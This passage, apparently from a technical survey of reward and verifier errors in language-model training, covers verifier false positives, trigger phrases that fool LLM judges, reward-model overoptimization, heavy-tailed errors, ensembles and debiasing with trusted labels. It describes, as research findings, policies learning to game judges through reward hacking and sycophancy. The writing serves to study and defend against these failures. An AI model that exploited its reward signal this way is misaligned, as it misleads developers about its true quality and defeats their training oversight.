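A response with the phrase earns 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. If the policy cannot get better at honest attempts, the formula for the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of using the phrase by $\exp(0.7/0.1)$, or about 1,100. The phrase then appears in 92% of responses. If the phrase worked only half the time, its advantage would be 0.2 and the share of responses containing it would rise to only 7%.

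Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found this pattern in controlled arithmetic experiments. The damage depended on the advantage of the triggering feature multiplied by how often the policy initially produced it. According to Gupta and Joshi, one trigger reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, another held it at 64.3%, and the policy did not exploit one that worked half the time. Systematic false negatives acted much like random noise, because a policy gains nothing by producing responses that the verifier wrongly rejects.

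Policies also find triggers in real verifiers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a language-model judge, and 94% of its outputs became the same stock opening. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), Li, Wu and Liu found that training on mathematics collapsed in five of ten runs with different random seeds. They then trained the judge to reject known triggers, which cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

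Systematic false positives do little harm if the policy doesn't learn to trigger them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a policy with incomplete unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. The reward during training was 8.4 points too high, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

A single measurement of $J$ before training is therefore a poor predictor of collapse, which is another reason to keep re-checking the current policy's responses. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when training switched to a trusted verifier every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required switching every second step.

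### When the true error rates are not enough

The forward correction can fail even when the developer knows the exact error rates, as it did when Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Gupta and Joshi report that these replacements lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were.

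Suppose the answer key for a prompt contains the policy's most common mistake, and that 40% of responses are correct, 35% make that mistake, and 25% are wrong in other ways. The verifier rejects every correct response, so $f_n = 1$. It accepts 35 of every 60 wrong ones, so $f_p = 0.58$ and $J = -0.58$. Prompts with a correct key have $J = 1$. A correction based on average error rates rescales both kinds of prompt by the same positive factor, so it still trains the policy to repeat the mistake. Only repairing the answer key worked in Zhu and Kang's tests.

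Zhu and Kang also argue that earlier claims of robustness relied on contaminated data. When they rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were correct.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes a correction that does not assume constant error rates. A trusted checker audits a random share of the accepted responses. If it audits 5%, each wrong response it finds counts 20 times, which gives an unbiased estimate of how much wrongly accepted responses contribute to the update. Subtracting this estimate leaves the update that makes correctly accepted responses more common. The method can handle errors that depend on format or wording, but small audits make the estimate noisy, and it does not recover correct responses that the verifier rejects.

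### Rewards computed from small groups

Some rewards depend on how often the policy gives an answer. A developer might reward common answers to encourage consistency, or rare ones to encourage variety. Many such methods estimate an answer's probability $q$ from its share of the $K$ responses in a group, then take the logarithm. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) point out in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* that this creates a Jensen gap.

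The share has a variance of $q(1-q)/K$ and the logarithm has a curvature of $-1/q^2$, so the average error is about

$$-\frac{1-q}{2Kq}.$$

With 16 responses, this is −0.03 for an answer with a probability of 50% and −0.28 for one with a probability of 10%. Mohri and colleagues conclude that the error discourages rare answers and so reduces exploration.

However, this calculation treats the count as independent of the response that receives the reward. In their algorithm, each response counts towards its own answer's share, so the count is always at least one. To first order, this reverses the sign of the error. For the answer with a probability of 10%, the exact error is +0.33, so a rare answer that does appear receives too much reward. Counting the answer only among the other $K-1$ responses restores independence, but the count can then be zero, which makes the logarithm undefined.

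Mohri and colleagues' solution is to use a polynomial reward, which a developer can estimate without bias. If an answer appears $X$ times among $n$ independent responses, then

$$\frac{X(X-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

equals $q^2$ on average. For 4 appearances among 15 other responses, it gives 0.057, whereas squaring the observed share gives 0.071. Higher powers work in the same way, up to the $n$th.

The logarithm of $q$ has no unbiased estimate, because the average of any function of the count is a polynomial in $q$. Mohri and colleagues instead precompute a table of the best reward for each possible count. The largest error, weighted by $q$, shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$, the fastest rate any estimator can achieve. The lookup adds no overhead during training. They support the method with proofs rather than training experiments.

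GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is a nonlinear function of a small sample. With a verifier that makes no errors, a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, this division alone reduces GRPO's average signal to 54% of its large-group value. Unbiased rewards therefore do not guarantee an unbiased GRPO update unless the developer also drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

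## Optimizing against a reward model with fixed errors

Noise that is redrawn each time a response is scored averages out over training, but a trained reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response. Even if these errors average to zero over all responses, a policy trained to maximize the score will favor the responses with positive errors.

### The best of sixteen responses

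Suppose the true rewards $X$ of possible responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is $W = X + U$, where the error $U$ is normal and independent of $X$, with variance $v = 1$. The reliability ratio $\lambda$ is then 0.5. A developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the winner's score averages 2.50. For normal variables, the expected true reward at a given score is $\lambda W$, so the winner's true reward averages only 1.25. With exact scores, the developer would have chosen a response whose true reward averaged 1.77.

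| Responses sampled | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Because of the error, the winner's score is twice its true reward, and the developer needs about 100 responses to get the true reward that 16 would give with exact scores.

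The errors average zero among responses with the same true reward, but not among responses with the same score, and the developer selects by score. Under Berkson error, which averages zero at any given score, the selected response's score would be right on average. Scoring that response again would reveal noise that changes between scorings, but not a fixed error.

In the *winner's curse*, the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85.

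AI researchers usually discuss this problem under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this version *regressional Goodhart* and point out that no inexact measure can avoid it. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it by far the most benign kind. In the table, more selection always finds a better response, even though the scores exaggerate the improvement.

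Selection can do worse when most of the options are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps those that appear to help. If a change lowers quality by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the system still accepts it 16% of the time, with an average measured improvement of about half a standard deviation when it does.

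### Exponential weights favor uncertain responses

Training with a KL penalty weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead of picking a single winner. If the reward model adds a fixed, normally distributed error $U$ with variance $v$, it multiplies the weight by $\exp(U/\beta)$. Completing the square, as for noisy importance ratios, gives the average of this factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{U/\beta}\big] = e^{v/(2\beta^2)}.$$

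At $\beta = 1$, the average factor is 1.28 for $v = 0.5$ and 2.72 for $v = 2$. Normalization would cancel the factor if all responses had the same $v$, but when $v$ varies, the policy moves towards the responses that the reward model measures least accurately.

Suppose a starting policy gives half its responses in a familiar style with $v = 0.5$ and half in an unfamiliar style with $v = 2$, and the two styles are equally good. The trained policy uses the unfamiliar style 68% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. The median error is still zero, so a typical unfamiliar response gains nothing. The shift comes from a few responses with large positive errors. Reward models usually have larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so optimization tends to move the policy toward the responses that the reward model scores least reliably.

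Equal noise also reduces the gain in true reward for a given KL divergence. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the reweighting raises the average score by 2, of which 1 is true reward and 1 is error. An exact reward would give the same true gain at half the KL divergence. At equal KL divergence, the noisy scores give $\sqrt\lambda$, or 71%, of the true gain from exact scores, the same share as in best-of-16 selection.

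### What shrinkage can change

The obvious correction is regression calibration, which here multiplies every score by $\lambda$. This corrects the estimated value of the top-scoring response from 2.50 to 1.25, but the same response still has the highest score. In KL-penalized training, it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$.

An accurate estimate is still useful when a developer must report how much a model improved or decide whether to release it. Econometricians have better tools for this, such as the estimates and confidence intervals derived in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024), which remain valid after selection. But as *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out, the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option the decision maker selects, not on its estimated value.

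Shrinkage can change which response is chosen if reliability differs between responses. Suppose the average reward is 0, one response scores 3 with $\lambda = 0.4$, and another scores 2 with $\lambda = 0.8$. Their expected true rewards are $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ and $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, so the second response is the better choice.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand about the options, then ranking the options by expected true value. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example. One box has an exact label of 50 gold coins, and nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

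The same correction works for KL-penalized training. The objective is linear in the reward, so the best policy given the available information weights the reference policy by $\exp(m/\beta)$, where $m$ is the expected true reward given the score. In the example with two styles, suppose true rewards have variance 1 within each style and $\beta = 1$. Training on raw scores favors the unfamiliar style by 2.1 to 1, while training on shrunken scores favors the familiar style by 1.2 to 1 because the reward model can identify the best responses in that style more reliably.

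Multiplying by $\lambda$ is exact only if the true rewards are normally distributed. *SAGE* (2026), which corrects the measured gains of winning prompts, points to a more general result called Tweedie's formula. If the errors are normal with variance $v$ and the scores have density $f$, the expected true reward at a score $w$ is

$$w + v\,\frac{d}{dw}\log f(w).$$

Far above the average, higher scores are rarer, so the derivative is negative and the formula lowers the score. For normally distributed scores, the formula gives $\lambda w$.

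Both versions need the error variance for each response, or at least for each type of response. This is hard to get when the errors are fixed, because the developer has to compare the scores with trusted labels or with other reward models. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it is not obvious what to assume about the true values beforehand. This is easier with a reward model, because developers can score thousands of ordinary responses to learn what is typical, but they learn little from this about the strange responses that a heavily optimized policy may produce.

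### When more optimization lowers the true reward

If the reward model's errors are normal, independent of the true reward and equally large everywhere, the true reward keeps rising with the score. In practice, the true reward often rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, whose labels were too expensive. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses using this model's scores, the "gold" rewards. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The labels always favored the response with the higher gold reward, so the smaller models' errors came from limited data and size rather than wrong labels.

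When they optimized against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a - b\log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. By the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

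Larger reward models and more data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, while training four times on the same data did not.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lost gain to regressional Goodhart, but they attribute the decline mainly to *extremal Goodhart*. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this happens when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. For example, if longer answers are better only up to 500 words, a reward model trained on short answers may keep rewarding length far beyond that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayesian methods can deal with regressional Goodhart, but that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship changes abruptly.

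The true reward can also fall without any such change, if mediocre responses have noisier scores than the others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores are exact for responses with a true reward below −1 or above 1, but have an error variance of 4 for those in between. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. The average true reward of responses scoring above different thresholds works out as follows.

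| Minimum score | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Excellent responses are rare, so 97% of the responses that score above 3 are mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores. As the threshold increases further, the average levels off and eventually rises slowly towards 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but a very high threshold still favors the best of the mediocre responses. A developer therefore needs to know where a reward model's errors are largest, as well as whether it is unbiased at each quality level.

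### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it does not limit the damage from errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Suppose an error exceeds $t$ with probability $q = 1/t^3$ under the starting policy. Now consider a policy that gives a response with such an error with probability $\alpha = 10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is about

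$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} = \frac{10}{t}\,\log(10\,t^2),$$

which is 0.16 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0025 at $t = 100{,}000$. The policy gets its high average score from one response in 10,000, at almost no KL cost, and its other responses are no better than before.

With normal errors of variance 1, $\log(1/q)$ is about $t^2/2$ instead of $3\log t$. The same approach then requires a KL divergence of about $5t$, or 500 at $t = 100$, so the penalty discourages it.

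The exponential weights lead to the same conclusion. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of $\exp(U/\beta)$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so no penalty is strong enough. A real model has a finite number of possible responses, so the average is finite, but a few extreme scores could still dominate it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful. The example with noisy mediocre responses shows why the independence condition matters.

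To test whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that scored highly under the larger model. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average score.

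This is reassuring, but it covers only two small models and one search method. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that errors are independent of quality, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't. But the theorem shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them.

Capping the scores removes heavy tails. This works well when extreme scores are almost certainly errors, but it distorts the goal if true rewards can also be extreme. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both exceed the cap.

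### Matching the KL budget to the data

How far should a developer optimize? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from the number of comparisons $M$. They assume that true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point can then gain no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

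The bound has two parts. First, a standard inequality limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2M$. If rewards are normal, the highest of them averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean. This limit is lower if only some of the responses are relevant to each prompt. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable procedure comes within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels.

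More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The useful KL budget grows with $\log M$, so with ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by at most about 2.3. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is about $\log n - 1$, so $n$ should grow at most in proportion to $M$.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold rewards. The learned reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization.

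The table shows how well different functions of $M$ fit these peaks for the smallest reward model with best-of-$n$ selection. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers made the noisy labels by drawing each preference from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
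| 33.6% changed | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out gains that grow in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. It distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ much less well, because each is nearly a linear function of the other over this range. With clean labels, the two larger models fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ significantly better, but with noisy labels the smallest model fits $\log M$ slightly better. The curves would differ more for much larger datasets. Another 500-fold increase would produce 77% as much gain as the last one under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and just as much under $\log M$.

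The design also limits how far the result generalizes. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The law may differ for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. A trained policy might have found new ways to exploit the reward model.

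A KL budget takes little compute and doesn't require estimating the error for each response. But the theory gives only the budget's rate of growth, so a developer still needs trusted labels to find the peak for at least one dataset. The budget also treats all responses alike. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like stopping training early, which avoids the decline after the peak but does not raise the peak. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

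### Pessimism and ensembles

A pessimistic developer lowers the scores of uncertain responses before optimizing. One possible penalty, based on the formula for exponential weights, is $v/(2\beta)$, where $v$ is the variance of the response's reward error. Subtracting it from the score multiplies the response's weight by $\exp(-v/(2\beta^2))$, which cancels the average advantage of noisy responses. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.25 for $v = 0.5$ and 1 for $v = 2$. Responses with positive errors still have an advantage over those with negative errors and the same $v$, because both receive the same penalty.

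A more common choice is to subtract a multiple of the error's standard deviation, but the result depends on the multiple. In the earlier example, if true rewards have variance 1, the response with a score of 3 has an error standard deviation of 1.22 and the one with a score of 2 has 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the first response ahead, by 1.78 to 1.5. Subtracting two puts the second ahead, by 1.0 to 0.55. Shrinkage picks the response with the higher expected reward and doesn't require choosing a multiple, but it does require knowing how much true rewards vary.

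Pessimism can guard against failure in the worst case. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses. But pessimism also penalizes good responses that are unusual, so the policy stays closer to what annotators have already seen.

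Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training an *ensemble* of reward models and measuring how much their scores disagree. Averaging the scores also removes some of the error. If five models have independent errors with variance $v = 1$, their average has an error variance of 0.2, and the highest-scoring of 16 responses is worth 1.61 instead of the 1.25 obtained with a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five models are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones by the earlier formula for effective votes, so the error variance is 0.6 and the chosen response is worth 1.40.

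Shared errors also make the ensemble look more reliable than it is. The variance between the five models' scores would be 0.5 on average. A developer who assumed independent errors would divide this by five and estimate the average score's error variance as 0.1, when it is 0.6. If all five models overrate the same kind of response by the same amount, their scores agree and the penalty for disagreement is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it, which fits this calculation. Scoring every response with five models also takes about five times as much compute.

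### Envelope sampling

Trusted labels can reveal errors that all the reward models share, if experts label the right responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose those responses when experts can label only a few. The developer uses the labels to recalibrate an AI judge, for example by revising its instructions, and then trains the policy against the recalibrated judge.

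Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to 100 bad responses whose true reward is −1, and correctly gives good responses 0. The bad responses together make up only 0.1% of the starting policy's output, so the judge looks accurate before training, as in the earlier example of a phrase that always fooled a judge. But after training at $\beta = 0.1$, 96% of the policy's responses are bad.

Labels on the starting policy's responses rarely cover the responses that the judge gets wrong. If each label corrects the judge only on the labeled response, Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that even after 71,000 labels, there would still be a 95% chance that the trained policy gives bad responses at least 72% of the time.

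They prove that the loss from training on the recalibrated judge, instead of the true reward, is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\;\mathrm{Var}(\text{remaining error}),$$

where the variance is over the responses that experts might label. The *coverage factor* $C$ is large if training could make some response common that the labeling sample rarely includes. *Envelope sampling* minimizes the worst case of $C$ over all true and recalibrated rewards within a chosen distance of the judge's scores.

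The developer first trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, then samples responses from that policy, keeping rarer responses with higher probability. The sample therefore includes both responses that the current errors promote and others that might become common after a correction. In the example, about 1,500 labels are enough to find all 100 bad responses with 95% probability.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage. Labeling responses from the policy trained against the uncorrected judge would take only about 800 labels, because that policy already gives the bad responses nearly all the time. Envelope sampling should help more when one serious error hides several smaller ones, because the first trained policy then exploits mainly the worst error, and correcting it shifts the next policy to the others. The usual alternative is to label new responses and retrain in several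 rounds, which corrects such errors one after another but needs more labels and training runs.

In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), recalibrating on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while recalibrating on the starting policy's responses did not. The guarantee requires the true reward to lie within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this. The recalibration must also generalize well from a few labels. Unlike an ensemble, the method can expose an error that every available reward model shares, because the labels come from experts.

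## Correcting a large noisy dataset with a small trusted one

A developer may have 20,000 comparisons labeled by an AI judge, but careful human labels for only 500 of them. Training on the AI labels builds the judge's bias into the reward, while training on only the 500 human labels gives a noisy reward estimate. Debiasing methods use the human labels to remove the bias and the AI labels to reduce the noise.

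### Correcting an average

Suppose the developer wants to know how often a new model beats an old one.

1. Average the judge's labels over all the comparisons. The new model wins 70%.
2. Average the judge's labels over the trusted subset. The new model wins 68%.
3. Average the human labels over the same subset. The new model wins 60%.
4. Add the difference between the human and cheap averages to the first figure, which gives $0.70 + (0.60 - 0.68) = 0.62$.

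The corrected figure is higher than the 60% from human labels alone because the judge gave the new model a win rate 2 points lower in the subset than overall. The subset probably contains slightly too many comparisons that the new model loses.

The same steps work for a training loss:

$$L_{\text{cheap}}(\text{all}) + \big[L_{\text{trusted}}(\text{subset}) - L_{\text{cheap}}(\text{subset})\big].$$

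If the developer draws the subset at random, the two losses on the judge's labels are equal on average and cancel, leaving the loss on the trusted labels. This holds whatever mistakes the judge makes, even if they depend on length or wording. Unlike robust DPO, which requires a flip rate, this correction requires no model of the noise.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named the approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*. The approach is also a special case of *doubly robust* estimation, which combines a prediction of the missing labels with the probability that each label is missing. The estimate is right in large samples if either the prediction or the probability is correct. Here the developer chose the sampling probabilities and knows them exactly,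 so the estimate is right in large samples even if the judge's predictions are wrong.

### How many trusted labels

Suppose the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of comparisons. The table gives the root mean squared error of several estimates, ignoring the small sampling noise in the 20,000 cheap labels.

| Estimate | 25 trusted labels | 500 trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels only | 0.080 | 0.080 |
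| Trusted labels only | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| Full correction | 0.088 | 0.020 |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Best mix of the last estimate and the cheap one | 0.057 | 0.017 |

With fewer than about 30 trusted labels, the full correction adds more variance than the squared bias it removes. If the judge's bias were 0.02 instead of 0.08, this threshold would be about 500 labels.

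The correction can also give a worse estimate than the human labels alone. It helps only if the difference between the human labels and the judge's labels varies less than the human labels do. *Prediction-Powered Inference* works out this condition for yes-or-no outcomes. The judge's error rate has to be below 25% when half the true answers are yes, and below about 9.5% when a tenth are.

The developer can improve the estimate by giving the cheap labels less weight, which means multiplying both cheap averages by a number $c$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $c$. The best value of $c$ is the covariance of the human and cheap labels divided by the variance of the cheap labels. In the example, $c$ is 0.61 and the corrected win rate becomes 0.612.

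With this weight and many noisy labels, the estimate's variance is $1-\rho^2$ times what the trusted labels alone would give, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this correlation to plan how many trusted labels to collect. Here $\rho$ is 0.58, so a standard error of 0.02 requires 400 trusted labels instead of 600. Keeping the judge's probabilities may reduce the number further, since a hard label treats 51% and 99% alike. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), this choice can materially affect how efficient the correction is.

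In practice the developer has to estimate $c$ from the same few trusted labels. Mani and colleagues show that the weighted version is guaranteed to improve on trusted labels alone only in large samples, contrary to what Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ with $n$ trusted labels, which is 0.21 for 25 labels and 0.10 for 102. Most judges meet this condition easily. A more practical problem is that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat $c$ as known. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating $c$ on each half of the labels and applying it to the other half fixes this but raises the required correlation.

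More cheap labels cannot push the variance below a floor set by the number of trusted ones. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get below it by accepting some bias. Their method mixes the corrected gradient with the cheap one. With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight on the corrected gradient is

$$\frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the correction}}.$$

In the win-rate example, this is 0.95 with 500 trusted labels and 0.5 with 25, which gives the last row of the table. The method adjusts its weights during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier corrections for reward models, DPO and GRPO in tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

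A developer with 25 trusted labels can estimate the bias only very roughly. The estimate has a standard error of 0.088, which is larger than the bias itself, and reusing the same labels adds no information. Mani and colleagues note that methods for combining biased and unbiased estimates tend to do badly when the bias is about as large as the sampling error.

### DeDPO

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the debiased loss to image-generation models. It started with 5,000 image pairs from FiFA, a human preference dataset, and kept the human labels for 25% of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, supplied the cheap labels. The paper repeated the experiment with a second dataset, HPDv2.

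The debiased loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with altered labels. Let $z$ be the human label and $\hat z$ the label from the judge, Qwen, each 1 if the first image wins and 0 if it loses. A pair without a human label keeps $\hat z$, and a pair with one gets $\hat z + 4(z - \hat z)$, where 4 is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels. If the two labels agree, this formula leaves the label unchanged. If the judge picks the first image and the human picks the second, the label becomes −3. When the model currently rates the images equally, the gradient from such a pair is seven times as large as it would be with an ordinary label. Qwen agreed with people about 80% of the time, so the whole correction comes from the roughly 250 human-labeled pairs on which they disagreed.

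The table shows PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, for two versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Model and data | DPO, human labels on 25% | DPO, human and cheap labels | DeDPO | DPO, human labels on 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD 1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

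On FiFA, DeDPO performed as well as training on four times as many human labels. HPDv2 is a weaker test because extra human labels barely helped there. When Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the noisy ones to 98,000, ordinary DPO's score fell from a peak of 21.82 to 21.69, while DeDPO's stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

Debiasing may not explain all of the gain. A correction can at best make cheap labels as good as human ones, yet in a test on 200 prompts, an AI judge preferred DeDPO's images to those of the model trained entirely on human labels by about 57% to 30%. Pham and colleagues also tried cheap labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance. With SD 1.5 on FiFA, DeDPO still scored 21.90, compared with 21.76 for the human labels alone. Debiasing cannot produce that improvement from labels that carry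 no information, but the amplified labels may have made the updates larger. With SDXL, the CLIP labels gave no improvement, as the theory predicts.

Like robust DPO, the amplified labels also make memorization more likely, because the loss for a label of −3 has no lower bound. The loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only for a fixed model, not for one that has already fitted the trusted labels. For a similar reason, the judge should not have been trained on those labels, because it would agree with them too often and the correction would shrink towards zero.

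### Doubly robust preference optimization

Even without a judge, a developer can generate unlimited unlabeled pairs from the reference policy. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use such pairs in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*. They first train an auxiliary preference model on the human labels, ideally one more flexible than Bradley–Terry. They then add the loss this model predicts for newly generated pairs to the ordinary loss, and subtract the loss it predicts for the labeled pairs.

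If the reference policy is the one that produced the labeled responses, the two added terms cancel on average. If the auxiliary model is correct, the subtracted term cancels the ordinary loss on average, and the newly generated pairs supply the correct preferences. Either condition is enough when the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model are also correct. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly prove that an algorithm stays consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

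In large samples, the method of Ye and colleagues reduces variance only when the reward or preference model is wrong. A wrong model fits different rewards to different sets of pairs, so the fitted reward depends on which responses the policy happened to generate. On Anthropic's dialogue data, an AI judge preferred the method's responses to DPO's in 78–81% of comparisons, and to those of the strongest alternative in 53–64%. The gains were smaller on a summarization dataset where the reference policy differed from the one that generated the labeled responses. The method treats the human labels as the target, so it does not correct the annotators' mistakes.

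### Judges that approve too much

Developers often have trusted labels for older models but none for a new one. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Beyond Consensus*, using 14 language models that wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged each other's feedback. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid.

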